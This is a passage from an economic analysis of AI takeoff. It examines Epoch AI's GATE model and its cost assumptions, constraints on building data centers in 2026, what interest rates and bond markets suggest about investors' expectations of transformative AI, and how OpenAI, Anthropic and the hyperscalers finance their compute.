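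Epoch AI bases the default two-year time constant on 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. It has no comparable data for the exponent. It chose a default of 4 because the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which it uses 2.

Epoch AI suggests values from 1 to 4 years for a and from 3 to 5 for χ. Doubling the stock of compute in a year would cost 2.3 times the base price per unit at the low end of both ranges and 156 times the base price at the high end. How fast compute can grow in the model therefore depends heavily on values that no one has measured. In its guide to the online model, Epoch AI says that GATE is most useful for studying the general dynamics of automation and that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

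Epoch AI's illustration of the time constant can also mislead. It says that with quadratic adjustment costs and a = 1 year, investors who double the stock in a year lose around 70% of their money to those costs. But the formula gives a loss of only a third when costs are quadratic (χ = 2), and a loss of 73% when χ = 4.

The default costs are probably too high for two reasons. First, GATE assumes that 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and even investment that only replaces this loss costs 2.3 times the base price. Second, Epoch AI takes the base price from what buyers paid for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, when companies were already expanding quickly. That price reflected some scarcity, so the formula partly counts scarcity twice.

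The formula also measures growth in computing power rather than in the number of chips. Suppose factories make the same number of chips each year, but the chips improve at 27.5% a year, GATE's starting rate. The compute stock eventually grows at 27.5% a year too, and factories add 57.5% of the stock each year, including replacements. GATE then puts the cost at 4.4 times the base price instead of 2.3, even though no factory has had to expand.

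GATE does include one physical limit on compute. Because chips give off heat, Epoch AI assumes they can use at most about 1% of the energy the Earth radiates in a year without serious environmental harm. With the most efficient chips that present technology could allow, this would support about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. That is 20 billion times GATE's assumed compute for running AI at the start of 2025, so the limit is too high to restrain spending during takeoff.

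GATE limits spending on hardware research through diminishing returns instead of a cap. Chips improve at a rate proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Raising the budget from GATE's starting value of $100 billion to Davidson's cap of $2.5 trillion would make chips improve about 1.6 times as fast. A planner would have little reason to spend that much unless faster chip progress were extremely valuable.

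### What is holding back construction in 2026

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting the growth of data centers (reported by Asianet Newsable in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Chip packaging is the production stage that joins processors and memory into a single unit. These limits affect spending in different ways, but none of them caps it at a fixed share of world output.

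Shortages of packaging and memory mainly raise prices. Suppliers can sell their limited output to the highest bidder, so companies may spend more while getting little extra compute. High prices also give suppliers a reason to build new plants. If these take about as long to build as the chip factories in Epoch AI's data, the shortage could ease in around two years, unless demand grows just as fast. The adjustment costs in GATE represent a similar effect.

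Power equipment is more likely to cause delays. A data center can't open without its transformers, even if they make up a small part of its cost, so its owner would pay several times the usual price for them. But if manufacturers have already sold several years of output, a higher bid mostly changes who gets transformers first. The number of data centers that can open won't rise until manufacturers expand production.

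Grid connections are even harder to buy, because a grid operator may first have to build new lines and substations. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA expects some will never go ahead. The grid therefore temporarily limits spending in those places, but worldwide it mostly delays projects and raises their cost, since developers can look for other sites or generate their own electricity. Some of the planned projects may also have been speculative, in which case the grid is holding back less spending than the shortfall suggests.

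The IEA expects data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). This implies growth of about 16% a year. Compute can grow faster than electricity use if chips become more energy-efficient, and spending can grow faster still if prices rise, so a limit on electricity does not set a fixed limit on spending.

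GATE represents all these bottlenecks with a single cost curve. But a data center needs chips, memory and electricity together, so extra money for chips achieves little without power to run them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, instead models the economy sector by sector. Each sector can grow only as fast as its existing capacity and the competing needs of other sectors allow, and people's consumption stays constant. Even if AI could do all human work and the economy reinvested everything it could, energy production would take more than two years to double. The industries that make capital goods are only a small part of US production today, and they would have to grow before the rest of the economy could.

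This suggests that spending couldn't jump to 10% of GWP just because investors wanted it to, not without steep price increases. A factory that makes clothes can't switch to making electrical transformers. But data centers use only a fraction of the world's electricity, so their supply can double without total energy production doubling. Data centers can outbid other users, who then pay more for their power.

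Local opposition to data centers comes partly from concerns about higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

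A ban can stop construction in a town no matter how much a developer is willing to pay. It reduces national spending much less as long as other towns accept the projects, although moving takes time and the remaining sites may be more expensive. The ballot results probably also overstate national opposition, because campaigners are most likely to get a measure on the ballot where many people already object. If whole states adopted similar restrictions, developers would have far fewer sites to choose from, and local politics could start to limit how much the United States builds.

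## How much would investors spend if they could foresee what AI will do?

The planner in Epoch AI's GATE model controls the whole world economy and knows in advance what every investment will achieve. Unlike the investors in the Full Takeoff Model, this planner spends mostly because of what AI will do later.

### The planner's choices

At each point in time, the planner divides world output among consumption, computing equipment, hardware research, software research and all other capital, such as buildings and machines. The planner values later consumption less than consumption now, and an extra dollar less when people are already rich.

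In *GATE*, money spent on AI first becomes effective compute by paying for chips and research. Better algorithms improve every existing chip at once, whereas better chip designs help only with chips not yet made.

The planner then splits this compute between training AI and running it. Training adds to a single, ever-growing training run. Extra computation at runtime can partly make up for less training:

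capability = training compute × (runtime multiplier)^(1/m)

Epoch AI puts m between 1 and 2. If m is 2 and the largest training run so far has used 10³⁰ FLOP, the planner can make the AI perform like one trained with 10³¹ FLOP by letting it use up to 100 times as much computation per task. Extra computation per task can replace training only within limits, so the hardest tasks still require a larger training run.

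More capability automates more tasks. Nothing happens until AI reaches a threshold a set number of orders of magnitude below full automation, a gap that Epoch AI borrows from Davidson. From there, automation rises in a straight line with each factor of ten:

share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (orders of magnitude crossed / size of the gap)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks AI can do at the start. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, each one automates a quarter of the remaining tasks.

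Finally, AI and human workers together produce output, using capital and natural resources. Tasks that only humans can do limit how much the other tasks add to output, and a parameter ρ sets how strongly. If AI does a share f of tasks in unlimited quantities and people move to the others, the standard formula for combining tasks, with ρ at its default of −0.65, multiplies the economy's total labor input by (1 − f)^(−2.54). This upper limit is 2.5 at 30% automation and 21 at 70%, so automating less than a third of work is already worth a lot to the planner. The extra output then pays for more investment, and the cycle repeats.

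### The default result

When Epoch AI launched *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that the model's default planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 65 times the capital expenditure of the five largest US technology companies that year.

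GATE's planner would put nearly all of the world's savings into AI unless people consumed less. It moves resources from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centers, even though these produce little of value at first and the model's adjustment costs make rapid expansion very expensive.

Potlogea and Ho attribute the result mainly to the value of human work. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. Investors can therefore profit from spending a huge sum just to reach full automation sooner.

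As a simplified example, suppose full automation is ten years away and will add $50 trillion a year to output, and the planner discounts the future at 5% a year. Bringing automation forward by one year is then worth about $30 trillion today, which would justify an extra $25 trillion of investment. If full automation were twenty years away, the same gain would be worth only $18 trillion today, too little to justify that investment.

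The $50 trillion is a better guide to what investors could earn than to what society would gain. If AI did exactly the work that people do now and those people then did nothing, investors would collect the wages but the world would produce no more than before. In GATE, who gets the income doesn't affect how much is invested. The model's planner invests because it can keep adding digital workers long after they outnumber the people they replaced.

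Under the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner invests $25 trillion because it foresees enormous growth, so anyone who rejects the growth forecast has little reason to accept the investment forecast.

### What happens when the planner knows or cares less

Epoch AI built optional add-ons that make the planner less ambitious. The first, a research wedge, makes the planner undervalue research. In reality, a company that discovers a better algorithm can't stop its competitors from learning from it, so the company has less reason to pay for the discovery than society does. A larger wedge makes the planner count less of the benefit to the rest of society. A wedge of 10 barely changes investment in 2025.

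Potlogea and Ho take this as a sign that uncaptured benefits don't fully explain why real investment is so much lower. But the wedge applies only to research and doesn't change how the planner values chips and data centers. A real company that builds these may also capture little of the benefit, and we can infer little about how much that matters from the wedge's small effect.

The second add-on makes the planner uncertain about automation. The planner holds several possible curves linking compute to the share of tasks automated, gives each a probability, and drops the ones that later results rule out. In Potlogea and Ho's test, there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can eventually automate all of them. If the two curves coincide up to 30%, the planner can't learn which is right until AI has automated that share of tasks, and by then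 the planner has already made much of the investment.

With this uncertainty and a wedge of 10, initial investment falls from 24% of GWP to around 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. A 50% chance of failure reduces investment by only a little more than a third because the expected gain is still enormous. Even in the bad outcome, automating 30% of tasks could more than double the economy's labor input.

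Investors could be uncertain about much more than this test includes. It assumes a 50% chance of full automation, which many investors would consider far too high. The planner also owns the whole economy, so unlike a company investing on the same odds, it can't go bankrupt or lose its money to a competitor with a better model.

A third add-on assumes that workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. This lowers the upper limit on labor input at 30% automation from 2.5 to 1.7 times today's level. Even with all three add-ons, the world economy grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year around full automation.

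### Why real investors spend so much less

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap but say they can't identify the main one. Besides failing to capture AI's benefits, investors might expect regulation to slow its adoption, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. They might doubt that AI can cheaply do physical work, which requires robots. Psychology could also play a part, since people tend to avoid bets whose odds they can't estimate, assume the future will resemble the past, and copy others.

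GATE's cost formula gives an estimate of how large these effects would have to be. With its default settings, when compute is expanding quickly, spending on it scales with the 4/3 power of the last unit's value. If investors expected a tax to take half the value, they would cut spending by about 60%, from $25 trillion to $10 trillion. Spending would fall to the actual level only if they expected to keep less than a twentieth of the value that the planner sees. The estimate is approximate because it treats all AI investment as spending on compute, but it suggests that no ordinary tax or regulation could close the gap alone.

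Several moderate effects could together close the gap, because they multiply. If investors saw a one in four chance of success, expected to capture a third of the benefits, and expected to lose half of that to taxes and delays, none of which seems unreasonable, they would value AI at a twenty-fourth of what the planner does.

Potlogea and Ho also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. In its launch post, Epoch AI called the immediate jump in spending unrealistic and linked it partly to the assumption that software alone can replace people in every task. Robots would add to the cost of automation and delay the returns. Epoch AI also warns that the program searching for the planner's best choices can go wrong, and recommends checking surprising results by changing the settings slightly.

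In a review that Epoch AI commissioned, the economist Ben Golub focuses on how a planner differs from a market. If markets existed for every relevant good and risk, competing companies would make the same investments as the planner, apart from the research benefits they couldn't capture. Golub would like the model to include taxes and subsidies, which would show how policies move investment away from the planner's choice.

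Competition could also push investment up. Golub points out that where the winner takes most of the market, companies may overinvest early to strengthen their claim on future monopoly profits. He also questions whether the world spends too little on AI research, since developers ignore both benefits and harms, such as political instability and the loss of control over weapons. GATE's planner counts none of these harms. A planner who counted them might invest much less than $25 trillion, so the figure doesn't show how much the world ought to spend.

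Golub's largest concern about the model itself is that ρ never changes. AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced employees might later supervise or replace them, which would change the bottlenecks. The value of reaching 30% or 50% automation depends heavily on ρ, so the planner's early spending does too.

Greenblatt instead criticizes GATE as too conservative. He thinks it makes "fatal" assumptions by effectively ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Such AI could speed up research and the construction of chip factories, and might find ways around the existing chip supply chain. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast. If he is right, a planner with true foresight would see even larger returns than GATE's planner does, and the gap between optimal and actual spending would be harder to explain.

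### What long-term interest rates reveal

Asset prices are evidence of what real investors expect, because expectations affect how much they will pay. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the best evidence is the real interest rate, which is the return on safe lending after inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so in either case lenders would demand a higher return.

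The textbook version of this argument is the Ramsey rule. With a term added for extinction, it is

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth of consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, and there is no risk of extinction, then 2% growth implies a 3% interest rate, and 30% growth implies a 31% rate.

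Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. To test whether expected growth raises real interest rates, they used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. In both, real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. Stock prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

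In the January 2023 blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He thinks investors aren't strongly confident of 30% growth, but that it's impossible to tell from rates whether they expect something milder, such as 5%.

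Even a substantial chance of 30% growth would be hard to see in bond rates. Suppose investors think a boom may start in 20 years, with growth of 30% a year for the last ten years of a 30-year bond. With the same values as before, the Ramsey rule gives the bond's real interest rate as follows.

| Probability of the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
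| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

This is because investors average the bond's value over the possible outcomes. A dollar paid in 30 years is worth 41 cents today without the boom and about 2 cents with it. A 10% chance of the boom therefore lowers the bond's price by only about 9%, which raises its annual interest rate by just 0.3 percentage points. Central banks, government debt and many other influences can move rates by more than that. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't consider a boom likely, but investors could still see a 10% or 20% chance of one. In GATE, a chance of that size could justify far more investment than companies are making.

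Other economists doubt that rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI creates new kinds of goods, for example, rich people may still value extra money highly and so keep saving. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In the model, AI enriches people who hold risky assets. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may become poorer, so they save more and push the safe rate down.

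### How bond markets react to new AI models

Interest rates reflect everything investors care about. To isolate the effect of AI, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed around the release of new AI models. The latest version of their study covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth or extinction, the Ramsey rule predicts that yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, will rise.

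US government bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed a similar pattern. Much of the decline came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models.

Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi compared these changes with changes around randomly chosen dates. Over the 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. The figure is 8% in a second test that allows for releases that cluster together. Over 30 trading days on each side, the figures are 13% and 15%, which is weak evidence.

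On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the predicted date of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the model releases and later around 13. Yields fell when the date moved earlier and changed little when it moved later, so investors weren't simply reacting to disappointing models.

Taken literally, the simplest version of the theory implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that would take 1.5 points off expected annual growth, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. In the 2025 working paper, Andrews and Farboodi mainly used this theory to interpret the results. They now consider its assumptions implausible and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain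 and lend it at low interest rates.

Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that yields could fall because good AI news makes US government debt safer. When growth speeds up, tax revenue rises much faster than spending. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. Investors who expect more growth would therefore accept lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although they checked only five-year insurance.

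The result also depends on which AI models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Open and closed models use similar technology, so if investors do react to them in opposite ways, they may be thinking about who will profit from AI rather than how capable it will become. With so few releases, the pattern could also have another cause.

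AI news doesn't explain the recent rise in interest rates either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day windows around AI releases, each of their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Higher rates are therefore not good evidence that investors have begun to expect transformative AI.

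### What companies' own spending implies

Wachter and Wachter look at the technology companies that decide how many data centers to build, rather than the people who price government bonds. They assume that these companies expect their last dollar of investment just to break even, and calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending projected for 2027. They then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years. Depending on how many occur, US GDP gains an extra 5 to 58 percentage points of cumulative growth by 2030.

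Their results also show how companies could expect rapid growth while interest rates on safe bonds rise only slightly. In their model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The future is so uncertain that people want more safe assets, which offsets most of the upward pressure that growth puts on the rate. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises by about three percentage points.

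This method shows what companies must believe if they are investing sensibly. But companies in the kind of race Golub describes might build more than they expect to pay off for the industry as a whole. Investors have also misjudged new technologies before. The Federal Reserve (2026) points out in a note on AI investment that the nineteenth-century canal and railroad booms both ended with substantial overcapacity, although the technologies greatly raised productivity.

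## Can AI revenue pay for more compute, or must outside investors pay first?

A company that expects AI to pay off later still has to pay for compute now. The money can come from what customers pay for AI, from the company's other businesses, from selling new shares, or from borrowing:

compute spending = AI revenue left after other costs + profits from other businesses + money from new shares + net borrowing

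A company can also spend saved cash, but that cash came from one of these sources in an earlier year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can draw on all four. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI, so outsiders must cover any costs that their AI revenue doesn't.

### Finance in the takeoff models

Bio Anchors considers two of the four funding sources, companies' existing cash and their ability to borrow, but only to judge how high spending could go. It leaves out AI revenue.

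The FTM has no financing at all, because its spending grows at preset rates.

In GATE, the planner pays for compute out of world output, including whatever AI adds to it, and there are no companies, shares or loans. This is a fair simplification for the world as a whole, because shares and loans only move savings from people who have them to companies that want them. But because the planner never has to persuade anyone to invest, GATE can't represent a year in which the world has plenty of savings and AI companies still fail to raise money.

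The source of funding affects how fast AI spending can grow and how suddenly it can change. A company that pays for compute only out of AI revenue can increase its spending only as fast as that revenue grows. Outside investment lets spending run years ahead of returns, but it depends on what investors expect, and one piece of bad news can change many investors' expectations in the same week. Profits from a company's other businesses fall somewhere in between. Managers can spend them on AI without raising new money, but only up to the amount those businesses earn.

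Companies mostly have to sell shares to pay for a long shot, because a lender gets only the agreed repayment however well the project does. Suppose a project has a one in four chance of returning ten times its cost, and otherwise returns nothing. Shareholders would get back 2.5 times their money on average, but a lender would have to charge 300% interest just to break even. Companies can borrow cheaply only if they have steady earnings or assets that a lender could seize.

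### A toy example

Suppose an AI company has $10 billion of revenue available for reinvestment this year and spends $40 billion on compute. Its revenue doubles every year, while its spending grows 50% a year. The ratio of spending to revenue starts at four and shrinks by a factor of 2 / 1.5 each year, so revenue catches up after

ln(4) / ln(2 / 1.5) = 4.8 years

Outside investors have to cover the gap until then. The gap is $30 billion in the first year, then $40 billion, $50 billion, $55 billion and $42.5 billion, or about $218 billion in total. It grows through the fourth year even though the company's revenue is growing much faster than its spending. If investors stopped paying after two years, the company would have to cut its third-year spending from $90 billion to $40 billion.

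The result is very sensitive to revenue growth. The table keeps spending growth at 50%.

| Revenue growth per year | Years until revenue catches up | Outside money needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8 | $218 billion |
| 75% | 9.0 | $956 billion |
| 60% | 21.5 | $83 trillion |
| 50% | never | no limit |

If revenue growth slows from 100% to 75%, the time until revenue can pay for the compute nearly doubles, and the amount outside investors must put in first more than quadruples. At 60% growth, they would have to put in most of a year's world output.

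Growth usually slows as a company gets larger. Suppose revenue still doubles in the first year, but each year's growth rate is a fifth lower than the last: 100%, 80%, 64%, 51%, 41%. The ratio of spending to revenue falls from 4 to about 2.3 after four years, then rises again. Revenue never catches up unless the company also slows its spending growth.

The example treats the two growth rates as unrelated, but AI companies need compute to earn revenue. If a company spends a fixed share of each quarter's revenue on the next quarter's compute, then

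growth factor of compute spending = revenue per dollar of compute × share of revenue spent on compute

A company that earns $2 per dollar of compute and spends 60% of its revenue on compute can increase its compute spending by 20% a quarter without outside money. If competition forces it to cut prices and it earns only $1.50, spending the same 60% shrinks its compute budget by 10% a quarter. A fairly small drop in revenue per dollar of compute can therefore end a company's ability to finance rapid growth from revenue.

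### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its finances are well documented. It filed an S-1, the prospectus that US regulators require before such a sale, on October 26, and added third-quarter results on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers the new figures. OpenAI is still private, so its recent results come from press reports. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) collects many of these reports.

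| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | about $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow in 2026 | −$45 billion expected for the full year | +$6.6 billion from operations, January–September |
| Compute plans | $856 billion for 2026–2030 | $895.4 billion committed, half of it due by the end of 2030 |

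OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company expects growth to speed up in 2027, with revenue rising 2.7-fold to about $35 billion in 2026 and then tripling to $105 billion.

OpenAI's spending has also grown faster than planned. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Adding revenue to the burn suggests that it will spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled in 2027 and OpenAI didn't cut its spending, it would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion.

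In a July 2026 presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In February it had told investors around $600 billion, although that figure may have covered less. It expected $840 billion of revenue over the same five years, according to a Chinese report on the presentation (凤凰网, 2026, *AI太烧钱*). Even if OpenAI met every revenue target, its revenue wouldn't quite pay for this spending, and it has many other costs.

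The same presentation put the total cash shortfall at $278 billion, less than the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May. Stan explains that cash burn can fall while compute spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. A partner borrows to build a data center, and OpenAI covers the cost later through rent. On the July forecast, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 would run out in 2028. The higher burn since then makes an earlier date more likely, unless OpenAI gets new money.

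OpenAI is finding it harder to raise new money. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) cites market reports that OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. In early December, OpenAI was still trying to close the round and had given investors more time. Borrowing is also expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

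Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times its level a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter but a net loss of $23.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of the difference is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, it had to record a larger debt, but it paid out no cash. OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts its 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion, but its spending exceeded its revenue by only $21 billion. Cash flow is the best guide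 to how much outside money a company needs. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier, according to the research firm Sacra.

Anthropic now earns enough revenue to finance growth in its compute spending. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company earned 69 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, so it couldn't have sustained that spending even by putting all its revenue into it. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 per dollar. Its compute bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, or 85% of second-quarter revenue. That is about 1.77 times what it spent on compute in the second quarter (2.08 × 0.85), an increase of about 77%.

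In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending fell to $1.72. If 85% of revenue again went to compute, compute spending could grow 46% in the next quarter. Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to $5.0 billion of compute it rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. The ratio understates what Anthropic earns per dollar of compute used to serve customers, because part of the spending goes to research on future models.

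Anthropic has signed long-term contracts to replace the expensive short-term compute. According to 吕, it has committed $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, with about $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. The $69.8 billion is close to a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace, about $68 billion. After September 2027, payments average around $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to cover these payments, or three times its present pace. It would reach that in less than a year if revenue kept growing at 47% a quarter.

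Anthropic's customers have promised it far less money than it has committed to infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers' remaining contracts were worth about $10.8 billion. The October filing listed $630 billion of infrastructure deals, and Anthropic can't cancel deals making up 70% of that value. The company is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

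Anthropic also has a large reserve of outside money, with $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line. Its share sales in November raised another $117.6 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). It sold roughly 8% of the company at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and would have had to sell 16% to raise the same amount at half that valuation. Investor optimism therefore lets it fund more compute for each share it sells, and a fall in share prices can slow spending even if no customer leaves.

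### The companies that build the data centers

Anthropic's cash flow is positive partly because partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft bought the chips and put up the buildings it uses. These partners are hyperscalers, companies that run enormous data centers and rent out computing power. Anthropic pays them rent out of its revenue, but they had to cover the upfront spending years earlier. As a result, Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026.

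For years, hyperscalers could pay for more compute out of their profits from advertising, online retail and ordinary cloud services, but they no longer can. In August 2026, the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would all have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). In other words, the cash from all of each company's businesses wouldn't cover its investment. S&P doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

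The companies are filling the gap with debt, new shares and long leases. They also use special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that borrow to own a data center and lease it out. The hyperscaler may promise to compensate the vehicle's investors if the building and chips are worth less than expected when the lease ends. The promise costs nothing at first and may not appear as ordinary debt, but the hyperscaler would have to pay when demand for compute was weak and it could least afford to. S&P says these arrangements make it harder to assess how much risk a company has taken on.

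S&P's forecast of a recovery depends on AI revenue growth speeding up and capital expenditure growing more slowly from 2028, which S&P generally assumes in its models. If revenue growth took two years longer to speed up, the companies would need outside money for longer, as in the toy example.

Strategists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2026 that the five largest US hyperscalers (the companies on S&P's list without SpaceX) would need about $300 billion a year from AI in the coming years to break even on their spending, according to البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026), an Arabic report on the bank's note. For the companies to earn strong returns, users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications.

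The break-even figure looks low. Goldman expects these companies to invest about $2 trillion in 2026 and 2027 combined. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, replacing what wears out costs $340 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. Goldman may assume that chips last longer or count some of the investment toward other businesses.

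The $300 billion is also a target for hyperscalers' revenue, and users don't have to supply all of it. When OpenAI rents compute with investors' money, the hyperscaler records AI revenue. Hyperscalers could therefore break even for several years while the companies renting from them lose money. Goldman's $1 trillion is a better test of whether AI pays for itself, because it measures user spending.

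### When suppliers invest in their customers

Some of the outside money comes from companies that sell to AI developers. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They bought a class of stock that generally has no voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as mainly "strategic business partners."

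Part of this money can return to the companies it came from. Suppose Nvidia pays Anthropic $1 billion for shares, and Anthropic uses it to rent compute from Microsoft. Microsoft then buys more chips from Nvidia, which pays TSMC to manufacture them and Micron for memory. Nvidia has in effect exchanged chips for shares, and Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC and Micron all report higher sales even though no user of AI has paid anything.

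When Nvidia invests in Anthropic and Anthropic buys Nvidia's chips, the sales are real, but they are evidence of Nvidia's confidence in Anthropic rather than of customer demand for AI. An analyst who looks only at chip sales would miss this difference. If users later spend less than expected, Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its Anthropic shares would both fall. Supplier finance also makes revenue a worse guide for takeoff models, because a modeler who treated all AI-related sales as returns available for reinvestment would count investors' money as AI earnings.

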